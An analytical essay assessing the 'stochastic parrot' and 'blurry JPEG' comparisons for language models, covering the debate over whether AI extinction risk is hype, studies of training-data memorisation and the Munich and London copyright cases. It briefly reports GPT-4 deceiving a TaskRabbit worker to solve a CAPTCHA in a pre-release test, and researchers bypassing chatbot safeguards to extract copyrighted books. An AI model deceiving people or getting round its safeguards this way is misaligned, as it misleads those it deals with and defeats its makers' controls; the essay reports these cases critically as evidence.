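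Harper's description is true of ChatGPT in the commenter's sense and false in Piper's, but neither sense is much evidence of what ChatGPT can do. Piper has better evidence from her own use of Claude. While she was writing, it downloaded GPT-2 and had it running within five minutes, and in another tab it was modifying a video game. When the game crashed, Claude found the error message in a screenshot on her desktop and fixed the problem. The commenter spent so long on subtle bugs in a feature written by one of Anthropic's models that, at best, using the model saved no time. These are only two anecdotes, but they concern ability, which is what Piper and the commenter most want to argue about.

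### "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u"

Altman's one-line post applies the comparison to everyone. It can mean that people are no better than parrots, or that the description can't be very damaging if it fits people too.

Bender answers the first of these in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities*, where she responds to AI leaders who say that humans are stochastic parrots too, though she doesn't name Altman. She says people reuse phrases they pick up from others because the phrases mean something to them and because they want to communicate. In her view, putting a language model on a level with people by looking only at the words people produce devalues "what it means to be human".

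In her 2025 lecture slides, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender uses the question "But how do I know that you're not just a stochastic parrot?" to introduce a discussion of dehumanisation. She defines dehumanisation partly as failing to perceive another person as fully human. She quotes the researchers Baria and Cross, who write that comparing the brain to a computer makes the mind seem simpler than it is and credits the computer with too much wisdom.

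The charge of dehumanisation doesn't show that Altman is wrong, because a claim can be demeaning and still be true. Bender's point about communication does count against him, because she defines a stochastic parrot as something that combines words without reference to meaning, and people usually have something they want to say.

Hinton's description of how people choose words makes the comparison with language models more plausible. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he points out that when you are halfway through a sentence, a word comes to mind because it fits, and you have no idea how you decided that it did. He thinks the choice draws on more or less everything you have ever learned. That may be a good account of how people find words, but people can find words this way and still have decided beforehand what they want to say, such as a request for the salt.

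As an argument, Altman's joke works against the claim that anything that learns language from the statistics of what it hears can't understand it, because children learn a good deal from those statistics. It doesn't work against Bender's view that, to learn language, children also need to share situations and intentions with other people.

### Testing the debunking arguments

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine two ways of arguing that language models have no mental states. (Two of the four authors work at Google.) One, which they call the etiological strategy, explains a model's behaviour by how it came about. If a model writes "I'm sorry to hear that" because such words usually follow bad news in its training text, we seem not to need sympathy, or even understanding, to explain it. People mostly use the autocomplete comparison in this way. But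 explaining the words by training rules out explaining them by understanding only if a system can't come to understand by being trained to predict, which is the point in dispute. Grzankowski and colleagues complain that debunkers keep assuming what they are supposed to prove.

The robustness strategy relies on failures. If a student does well on one teacher's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, we suspect that she has memorised the answers. Niven and Kao's experiment on BERT used the same reasoning. Grzankowski and colleagues accept the method but warn that a failure may have another cause. For example, models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word as two or three tokens, not as letters. People also make systematic mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although Noah built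 the Ark. Nobody concludes from this that they can't understand questions.

Enough excuses like these could explain away any failure, so each needs its own evidence. The excuse for miscounting the letters in "strawberry" has such evidence, because anyone can check how the software splits the word into tokens. But tokenization would not explain why GPT-4 was much better at ciphers with a shift of 3 than a shift of 2, because both turn words into strings of unusual tokens.

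Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that we may credit models with states such as knowledge and belief unless there is a particular reason not to, but should be much more cautious about consciousness. They start by comparing a model to a pen-pal. If you had exchanged letters with someone for years, you would assume they had a mind, and it would be arbitrary to drop that assumption just because the letters turned out to come from a machine. But a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so we would expect its letters to sound like a person's whether or not it understood them. They are therefore weaker evidence of a mind than the same letters from a stranger.

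The two camps thus disagree about who has to prove what. At the Computer History Museum debate, Bender said that the claim that language models understand is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. According to the museum, her opponent, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, said that standard tests can't show understanding and that one can only judge it by questioning a system and seeing how deep it can go.

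Researchers who worked on language were no closer to agreement. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey by Julian Michael and colleagues in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, 51 per cent of respondents agreed that some model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Respondents decided for themselves what counted as non-trivial.

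## The case that AI risk is hype, and its use of the comparisons

In 2023 the dispute over whether language models understand anything turned into one over which dangers governments should worry about. Some researchers and executives feared a loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct them. Others called this fear hype, including several who had helped write the stochastic parrots paper or had adopted its comparison.

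The paper was itself a warning, with "dangers" in its title. But those dangers come from what companies build and how people read the results, so a model need not be clever to cause them. On 17 March 2023, Gebru and her co-authors looked back on the two years since publication at an event for about 3,300 people. *Stochastic Parrots Day*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google, says that many of the harms in the paper have since occurred. Its examples include the exploitation of workers who filter hateful content and an engineer's claim that chatbots are sentient. If a false belief about a chatbot's mind is one of the harms, people who encourage that belief add to the harm, even if they mean to warn the public.

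### The pause letter and the authors' reply

Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to step in if they did not. The letter begins by stating that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". The note to that sentence cites works in alphabetical order, starting with the stochastic parrots paper. The list also includes Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a report by Joe Carlsmith on whether AI that seeks power could threaten humanity's existence.

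The paper supports only part of that sentence. It argues that language models pose risks to society, but not that they have human-competitive intelligence, which is why Bender objected to the citation. But both the paper and the letter say that laboratories were rushing to build larger models without weighing the risks.

In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell said that the letter took "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and that ignoring active harms was a privilege that some people don't have. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that Elon Musk's foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million. Some signatures were fake, including those of Yann LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

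The DAIR Institute (2023) published the authors' joint reply on 31 March. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, which they noted they had made in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, because the letter directed attention to imagined "powerful digital minds". They said the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, and named three: worker exploitation and data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. The criticism about synthetic media was unfair, since the letter asks whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, and the watermarks are meant to help with that.

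Their other main objection is about responsibility. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote, and describing a system as an agent hides the role of the people who chose to build it. They wanted regulation to make companies label synthetic media, disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate. This argument doesn't depend on models being parrots. The owner of a dangerous dog is responsible for it even though the dog acts on its own, so someone who fears losing control of AI can fully agree that its builders are accountable.

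The Future of Life Institute answered the charge of hype the same day in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). It says that current systems are already competitive with people at many tasks and that no natural law prevents further progress, though it accepts that it may be wrong about this. It also says that present and future harms "are not mutually exclusive challenges", and mentions its support for the EU's AI Act.

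Its evidence includes a test before GPT-4's release in which the model tricked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, into solving one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. OpenAI told the story in GPT-4's system card, a document describing a model's training and failures. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) points out that the card left out the human testers' prompts and interventions, and suggests that companies volunteer such stories because they are "the best advertising money can't buy". The missing details matter a great deal if the story is used as evidence that GPT-4 would decide to deceive people, but less for the institute's point that people could prompt it to do so.

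### From "no understanding" to "fantasy"

A second statement, one sentence long, appeared in May 2023. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that more than 350 people had signed it, including Sam Altman, Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind.

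Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist and DAIR's director of research, responded that summer in the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They liken language models to enormous versions of the Magic 8 Ball, a toy that answers any question with a stock phrase, and write that the models have no understanding of text, "let alone the ability to reason". Later they call the idea of machines going rogue and destroying humanity a fantasy. They don't explain how the second claim follows from the first. Most of the article is about present harms, including wrongful arrests, wage theft and deepfake pornography.

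Bender and Hanna (2025) make the case at book length in *The AI Con*, which begins at a US Senate forum in late 2023. Senator Chuck Schumer asked the participants for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe, and the answers ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. Bender and Hanna say that such figures rest on fantasy, not data, and call talk of p(doom) "a ruse" that keeps people in awe of the industry and distracts them from its daily harms. They contrast it with the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his two young daughters after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence to a shop thief. Facial recognition software is not a language model, so the parrot comparison does not apply to his case. Bender and Hanna would say that this supports their argument, because they think the label "AI" makes unrelated products seem as intelligent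 as chatbots appear to be.

The book argues that "boosters", who expect AI to solve our problems, and "doomers", who expect it to kill us, make the same mistake. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* had made a similar point soon after the pause letter. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, an interview about the book, Bender says that both groups believe AI is real, imminent and inevitable, and disagree only about the outcome. She also objects to what she calls "citations to the future", in which people excuse a product's faults by describing what a later version will do, and says that nobody sells a car that way.

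That is a good rule for buyers, but safety policy also has to consider accidents that haven't happened yet. The word "inevitable" also fits poorly with the people who signed the pause letter, since they were asking laboratories to stop. The Future of Life Institute has since published a statement, with about 134,000 signatures, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

Hanna tells KQED that boosters and doomers are often the same people. Her example is AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose scenario has two endings, one of them human extinction. She says he works at OpenAI, but he had left in 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly. Altman would have been a better example, because he signed the extinction statement while running OpenAI.

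*The ouroboros of hype* (Walters, 2025), a review of the book, quotes a passage that makes a related accusation. Bender and Hanna write that people worried about humanity's future ought to be working hard to decarbonise, but that we see a rush towards larger models that use more energy instead. This is awkward for executives who warn of extinction while building those models, but it does not count against campaigners for a pause, which would have delayed the training of larger models.

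Gebru has focused on where the fear comes from. In 2024, she and Émile Torres argued that the pursuit of human-level AI belongs to a family of ideologies they call TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. As Bender summarises their work, these movements have overlapping members and roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and they treat present suffering as immaterial compared with a far future with vast numbers of simulated people. This history may explain why some people find the subject so absorbing, but it doesn't show whether engineers will be able to control a particular system.

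The economist Brad DeLong makes the clearest use of a comparison directly against loss-of-control risk. His *Notes on the Berkeley "The AI Con" Book Launch Event* (2025) sets out what he takes to be the view of the statistician Cosma Shalizi, that language models are technologies for sharing what people already know. On this view, someone who demands that we shut AI down before it kills us is like a person raving that library card catalogues must go into steel cages "lest they go feral". A card catalogue does nothing until somebody opens a drawer, so whether the comparison applies to a particular AI system depends on how much that system can do without being asked. This can vary even between systems built on the same model, because people can connect it to very different tools.

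### Harper's article and Chiang's earlier essays

In June 2025, Tyler Austin Harper brought the case to a wide audience in the Atlantic with *What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works*. As The Argument quotes him, he wrote that language models "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything, and that people fail to grasp that the models "mimic and mirror" instead of thinking and feeling. "Cannot" and "will not" turn a description of existing models into a claim about all future ones. (Kelsey Piper's objection to his account of how chatbots write concerned existing models.)

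Harper is most concerned about the harm to people who believe the sales talk. An extract in Slashdot's *'AI Is Not Intelligent'* criticises Mark Zuckerberg for first promising that Facebook would help friendship flourish and now offering AI friends to replace the ones people have lost. Harper takes comfort from a Pew survey in which 56 per cent of AI experts, but only 17 per cent of American adults, thought AI would make the United States better. The article therefore uses next-word prediction mainly to argue against the idea that chatbots are companions with minds. This argument counts against loss-of-control risk only if a machine has to think or feel before it can get out of control.

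Chiang was sceptical about superintelligence well before he made the blurry JPEG comparison. In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, he discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI told to pick strawberries that destroys civilisation to plant more of them. He argued that technology companies already behave like this, pursuing growth without asking whether it is a good idea. He suggested that when their leaders imagine a superintelligence, they imagine unrestrained capitalism.

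His 2021 New Yorker essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, disputes the idea that an intelligent program could design a more intelligent one, which would design another, and so on without limit. One of his examples is a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions a computer can run. A good compiler can make itself faster by translating its own code, but repeating the process brings no further improvement. He adds that very intelligent people don't know how to make themselves more intelligent, and that human progress has come from large numbers of people building on one another's work. This last point is less reassuring than he intends, because a company can run thousands of copies of a program and have them build on one another's work too.

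Neither essay's argument depends on how language models work. The first could be right even if superintelligence is possible, since a justified fear can still reveal something about the people who have it.

### The argument in numbered premises

No single author states the argument in exactly this form, but a strong version of it would run as follows:

1. Language models do not understand what they write and have no goals of their own. *(Rests on a comparison, or on the theory of meaning behind it.)*
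2. A system without understanding or goals cannot escape human control, so warnings that it might are fantasy. *(Rests on a comparison.)*
3. Such warnings present the systems as enormously powerful. *(Stands without one.)*
4. It serves the companies for their systems to look powerful. *(Stands without one.)*
5. The warnings draw attention away from harms that are already happening. *(Stands without one.)*

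The conclusion is that the public and legislators should treat the warnings as hype and deal with the present harms.

Critics support the first premise with the argument about form and meaning and with the image of the parrot. The image is misleading about goals, because real parrots have them. In *"The AI Con" Con*, benthams objects that Bender and Hanna look only at text prediction and ignore the abilities that models gain from reinforcement learning.

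The second premise is the one critics most often leave unstated, and the comparisons make it seem too obvious to state. Nobody worries that a phone keyboard will escape human control, but the keyboard is harmless partly because it can only suggest words. The example therefore doesn't show that a lack of understanding makes a system safe.

Few would dispute the third premise, though a warning can also present a system as unreliable. To support the fourth, Bender and Hanna report that AI companies received $27.1 billion of venture capital in the second quarter of 2024, nearly half of all such investment. They accept that some of the sellers seem to believe their own marketing, so the argument does not require anyone to be lying.

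Two other critics think the companies gain in different ways, and neither relies on comparing language models to parrots. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with American cigarette makers, who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer unwelcome findings about smoking by asking for more research. In his account, AI companies instead fend off regulation by flooding the debate with possible future risks. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute sees the industry's talk of fear and uncertainty as an attempt to "manufacture public trust", citing as an example Anthropic's statement in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development.

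These accounts show a motive, but they don't measure how much investment or freedom from regulation the warnings bring. The warnings may also hurt the companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes employees who see rapid progress every day and regard the danger as a plain fact, while almost anything their companies tell the public about it sounds suspicious. If a company says its next system could be catastrophic, people ask why it is racing to build it.

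The motive is also harder to find in people who don't sell AI. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (May 2026), Bender and Hanna criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on AI as an existential threat. The panel included Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute behind the pause letter. The critics could reply that such people help the companies unintentionally. That is possible, but the critics would still have to answer these people's reasons for worrying.

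Researchers have tested part of the fifth premise, which is about attention. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, as a cause of immediate harm or as a benefit. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more in every case. This counts against the premise as applied to the public. It is weak evidence about legislators, who have limited time and may well spend a hearing on p(doom) that they could have spent on facial recognition.

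Even if the last three premises are all true, they don't show that the warnings are false. A company that sells burglar alarms gains from talk of burglary, and the talk may even distract people from fire safety, but burglaries still happen. Only the first two premises bear on whether the danger is real.

### People who accept one half of the argument

Gary Marcus, who called language models systems that are "just trying to autocomplete our sentences", accepts much of the first premise and rejects the second. He signed the pause letter and testified before the US Senate in May 2023 in favour of regulating AI. In an essay that March, *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he wrote that in the near term he worried less about superintelligent machines than about mediocre AI that is unreliable, has many users and can affect the world through other software. He thinks a system in that position is more dangerous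 if it doesn't understand what it is doing, so the deflationary description is one of his reasons for alarm.

But Marcus fears accidents and misuse by criminals more than a machine that pursues its own aims, which is the main concern in Bostrom's book. Bender and Hanna also worry about unreliable systems in important positions, and their book gives many examples. Marcus differs from them mostly in thinking that the danger could become catastrophic and that people who worry about longer-term risks are allies.

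Others reject predictions of catastrophe without thinking the systems are weak. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, says that companies can build "very useful, if not revolutionary" products on generative AI without moving towards existential harm, and asks them to stop what he calls "doom trolling". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went further in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, predicting that AI would improve almost everything people care about. He said it would not decide to kill us, because it is no more alive than a toaster, and accused some supporters of regulation of wanting to protect their businesses from competition.

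Like Bender and Hanna, Andreessen uses a deflationary comparison and an argument from self-interest, but he uses them to defend the industry they oppose. His toaster comparison is about whether AI has desires, not how well it performs. Even if a system that could run a laboratory were not alive, people would have good reason to ask what it might do there.

### What the comparisons do to readers

The American Dialect Society, whose members vote on notable words each year, chose "stochastic parrot" as its AI-related word for 2023. Most of the society's members study language, so the vote shows that the phrase had reached linguists and the press, but not how it affected anyone's beliefs about AI risk.

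Readers don't always find such descriptions reassuring. In *AI and the man behind the curtain*, the blogger jsr6720 quotes Harper's remark that models make "statistically informed guesses" about the next word, and calls it an oversimplification that gets to the heart of the matter. The blogger then warns that users don't know where their conversations end up and that chatbots reinforce what users already feel.

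Some experimental evidence suggests that descriptions of language models affect what people think the models are. In *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions* (2025), Allison Chen and colleagues assigned 470 people to watch a short video presenting language models in one of these three ways, or no video. They then asked how far the models had mental capacities such as intention and memory, but did not ask about catastrophe. People who watched the companion video credited the models with more of these capacities than the other groups did. The experiment shows that a flattering description can lead people to attribute more mental capacities to a model, but it is weaker evidence that a deflationary description leads them to attribute fewer.

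For *From Tools to Thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues collected more than 12,000 metaphors that a nationally representative sample of Americans chose for AI over a year, and sorted them into 20 main types. Over that year the metaphors became 34 per cent more human-like and 41 per cent warmer by the researchers' measures, so the public was moving away from the picture that "stochastic parrot" was meant to convey. The metaphors, together with the attitudes they implied, accounted for about 21 per cent of the variation in how much people trusted AI and 18 per cent in how willing they were to adopt it. Those are substantial associations for a survey, but they don't show which came first, because someone who already distrusts AI is more likely to call it a thief.

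Experience may matter more than either. Piper writes that how seriously the people she knows take AI depends above all on whether their daily work has given them a reason to use it. Axios describes a similar gap between AI company employees and everyone else. Both accounts are impressions, and people who expect little from AI may also be less inclined to try it.

No published study appears to isolate the effect of the parrot comparison on people's views of risk. Researchers could give some readers the parrot description and others a neutral account of the same model, then ask both groups how likely a loss of control is. The result is hard to guess, because a reader told that a model understands nothing might conclude that it is harmless or, like Marcus, that nobody should put it in charge of anything.

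## Do models copy their training text or go beyond it?

A parrot repeats what it has heard, while a blurry JPEG does not preserve fine detail exactly. Taken literally, the two comparisons lead to opposite predictions about what a language model writes. Researchers can test these predictions by comparing a model's output with its training text.

### Measuring memorisation

The usual test for memorisation is to give a model a passage from its training text and check whether it continues with exactly the words that came next. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues applied this test to a family of open models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. They estimated that the largest, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, had memorised at least 1 per cent of the collection. Larger models memorised more, and passages that were repeated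 many times in the training text were more likely to be memorised. Models also reproduced more of the text when given longer passages to continue, so figures like this one are minimums.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured memorisation book by book in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, because an author can't learn from an average over a whole collection how much of her own book a model contains. They tested 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books on which Meta, among others, trained its models. They picked half of the 200 at random. The other half included popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

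For each stretch of 100 tokens, Cooper and colleagues calculated the probability that a model which had read the first 50 would write exactly the other 50:

$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Multiplying 50 probabilities together normally gives a number very close to zero. Even if a model gave every correct token a probability of 90 per cent, the product, p, would be only about 0.5 per cent. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1 per cent, which requires an average probability of about 87 per cent per token. They repeated the calculation every ten characters through the book.

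A model that merely writes good English might conceivably pass this test by luck. To rule that out, the researchers ran the test on books published after Meta trained Llama 3.1. In one, a 2025 novel, every passage fell short of the threshold by a factor of more than a trillion, except the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

### One book almost entirely, another hardly at all

Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of passages drawn at random from Books3. But it had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*, and 96 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* lay within passages that passed the test. The figure for *The Alchemist* was 49 per cent, compared with 4 and 6 per cent for similar-sized models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved* it was about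 12 per cent, but this rose to nearly 80 per cent when the model was given 800 tokens beforehand instead of 50.

The table compares *Harry Potter* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. It gives the share of each book made up of passages that a model would reproduce exactly in at least 1% of attempts, and the share it would reproduce exactly in at least 50%.

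| Model | *Harry Potter*, 1 in 100 | *Harry Potter*, 1 in 2 | *Sandman Slim*, 1 in 100 | *Sandman Slim*, 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three models had both books in their training data, so a model doesn't memorise a book just because it has trained on it. Repetition explains part of the difference, because people quote and copy popular books all over the web. The seven largest models had all memorised the same two famous parts of *Beloved*. But repetition can't explain all of it, because newer Llama models usually memorised more of a given book than older ones of the same size. Cooper and colleagues say the reasons are not fully understood.

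The researchers also tested whether Llama 3.1 70B could write out a whole book, *Harry Potter*, rather than just continue short passages. They gave it only the book's opening words and the chapter numbers. The model produced a near-exact copy of all 304 pages, which scored 0.992 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in spacing, capital letters and italics. The researchers describe this as an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

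Companies that sell access to a model can add safeguards against copying. Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues tested four such models in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They had to bypass the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 to make them continue text from books, but didn't need to do so for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They recovered about 96 per cent of *Harry Potter* nearly word for word from Claude, 77 per cent from Gemini, 70 per cent from Grok and 4 per cent from GPT-4.1. The researchers used different settings for each model, so these figures don't show which had memorised the most. GPT-4.1 also eventually refused to continue, so its low figure may reflect that refusal more than what its parameters contain.

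### A picture with sharp patches

These results contradict Chiang's claim that anyone looking for an exact sequence will only ever get an approximation. A model cannot store an exact copy of its whole training text, but it can easily store a single book. *Harry Potter* is roughly 100,000 tokens long, so at 2 bits per token it would take up about 25 kilobytes. That is less than a millionth of what Llama 3.1 70B can store, using the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter. Memorising a text that appears often enough in training lowers the average loss more than using the same space for something rarer.

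A better comparison for a language model than a JPEG would be a photograph that is blurred almost everywhere but perfectly sharp in a few places. A JPEG program can't produce this mix, because it applies the same rounding to every square of the picture. Readers also can't tell which passages a model has memorised, because it produces memorised and new paragraphs equally fluently.

### How much of the wording is new

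The parrot comparison suggests that copying is normal, so we also need to know how much of a model's ordinary output is new. Researchers usually measure this by counting how many runs of, say, five words in the output never appear in the training text. Most long sentences that people write are new in this sense too, so the count means little unless it is compared with the same count for human writing.

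R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues made this comparison in *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021), using GPT-2, some smaller models and human text that the models had not trained on. For models trained on Wikipedia articles, 2 to 3 per cent of the word pairs they produced did not appear in the training text, compared with 6 per cent in the human text. For three-word runs, the figures were 17 to 22 per cent for the models and 31 per cent for people. Most of the models' runs of five or more words were new, and beyond six words, the models produced a larger share of new runs than people did. So these models mostly reused familiar short phrases but combined them in new ways. However, GPT-2 occasionally copied passages of more than 1,000 words.

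William Merrill and colleagues found almost the reverse in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024). They compared text from Pythia, a model with 12 billion parameters, with human text written after its training data had been collected. Pythia's text was less novel than the human text for runs of more than four tokens, and slightly more novel for shorter runs. Smaller versions of Pythia copied less, so differences in model and data size may explain why the two studies disagree. If so, the parrot comparison became a slightly better description of output as models grew.

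Some of the copying is harmless. For example, Pythia reproduced a 64-token sequence that occurs 213,000 times in the Pile. The sequence is code for loading Linux libraries, which a programmer would write the same way.

Neither of those studies covers chatbots in everyday use. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024), Michael Aerni and colleagues gave popular chatbots ordinary writing tasks, such as a letter or a tutorial. For some kinds of task, up to 15 per cent of the text consisted of snippets of at least 50 characters that also appear on the web. Text that people wrote for the same tasks overlapped with the web far less. In *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024), Ximing Lu and colleagues measured how much of a text can be rebuilt from pieces of existing web pages, which comes close to testing "stitching together" directly. On their index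 of originality, professional writers scored 66 per cent higher than language models on average, though this was a demanding comparison because the writers included Ernest Hemingway. Post-training to suit human preferences had lowered the models' scores by about 30 per cent.

### New wording and new ideas

All these studies count words, so a few substitutions can make old material look new. A ten-word sentence contains six runs of five words. If someone copies it and replaces the fifth and tenth words with synonyms, all six runs will probably be new, although the sentence still means the same. New material can also look old, as when a mathematician proves a new theorem in stock phrases that appear in thousands of other papers.

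For *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), 26 professional writers read passages by people and by models and judged whether particular expressions were novel and made sense in context. They were somewhat more likely to judge an expression creative if its wording was unusual. But among the quarter of expressions with the most unusual wording, they judged about nine in ten not to be creative.

For *All That Glitters Is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 research proposals written by language models. The experts concluded that 24 per cent of the proposals either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed heavily from one. A search for matching words would probably have missed these cases, because the models had reworded the originals. Some of the other 76 per cent may also have been unoriginal, since the experts could have missed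 sources. The study doesn't show how often human researchers do the same, because the experts didn't check human proposals in this way. New mathematical results are a better test, because mathematicians can check both whether a proof is correct and whether anyone had already published it.

### The stored copy in court

Cooper and colleagues say both sides in American copyright cases simplify what a model is. Authors call it a giant copying machine, while companies say it contains only "statistical correlations". Neither description fits, because the amount a model memorises varies so much from book to book. Courts in Munich and London had to choose between similar accounts in November 2025.

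In the Munich case, GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT would reproduce the lyrics of nine German songs. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the lyrics. GEMA's lawyers had obtained them from ChatGPT with simple requests and without web search, so the words must have come from the model itself. The output contained changes, but the court found the lyrics recognisable.

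OpenAI argued that its models reflect statistical patterns and do not store particular texts, as Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* reports. The judges disagreed and, according to the headnotes to LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), held that memorising a text in a model counts as reproducing it, even if nobody can identify a separate record of it among the parameters. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the output, because the requests were simple and did not provoke the copying.

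OpenAI appealed. In April 2026, Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reported its complaint that the judges had misunderstood the technology, because models do not store copies that anyone can call up. The appeal was still pending in August, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). OpenAI is right that a model has no file of lyrics to open, but if it reproduces the lyrics on request without looking them up, its parameters must contain enough information to produce them.

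In July 2026 the same Munich judges ruled against Suno, which makes a music generator. According to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*, they compared the way its model stores songs to MP3 and JPEG files, which also discard detail. Chiang had suggested in 2023 that the blurriness of language models might help companies that churn out web content avoid copyright infringement. The judges drew the opposite conclusion from the same comparison, since a JPEG of someone else's photograph is still a copy of it. They also wrote that not all models memorise their training data. GEMA had needed 176 identical requests to get the disputed version of one song, but only four for another. This judgment is not final either.

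In the London case, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, whose program Stable Diffusion generates images from descriptions. On 4 November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that the model was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. Sookman (2025), in *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, quotes her finding that the model's weights, or parameters, are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

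The two courts faced different questions, although PPC Land presents them as giving different answers to the same technical one. Getty acknowledged that the weights do not store its photographs, according to Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI the key intellectual property issues*, so the judge didn't have to decide what was in the model. She had to decide whether a model that stores no copies can still be an infringing copy because its makers copied pictures to train it. Getty had also dropped its claim about the images the program produces, as Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains, whereas in Munich the output was the main evidence of memorisation.

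Getty may have conceded too much, because Stable Diffusion had memorised some of its training images. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues tried the 350,000 images that occurred most often in its training data and recovered about a hundred, a tiny fraction. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on whether the model is an infringing copy, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* says the case was due before the Court of Appeal in 2026.

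A lot of money may depend on these questions. If Llama 3.1 70B is legally a copy of *Harry Potter*, then each download may be another copy, and Cooper and colleagues conservatively estimate a million downloads. They add that American courts have so far been unreceptive to the argument that a model is itself a derivative work of the books it was trained on.

### The result of Chiang's test

Chiang had also predicted that OpenAI would try to keep model output out of GPT-4's training data. We can't fully check this, because OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 doesn't describe how the company assembled the data. It does describe one use of model output in post-training. OpenAI had GPT-4 find invented claims in its own answers and rewrite the answers without them, then used the results to train the network that scores answers.

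OpenAI was more open about GPT-5. When the company launched the model in August 2025, Sébastien Bubeck, Bender's opponent in the museum debate, said OpenAI had used earlier models such as o3 to write teaching material for the new one. He thought this material taught complex subjects in a way the raw web could not. By Chiang's criterion, that counts in the material's favour.

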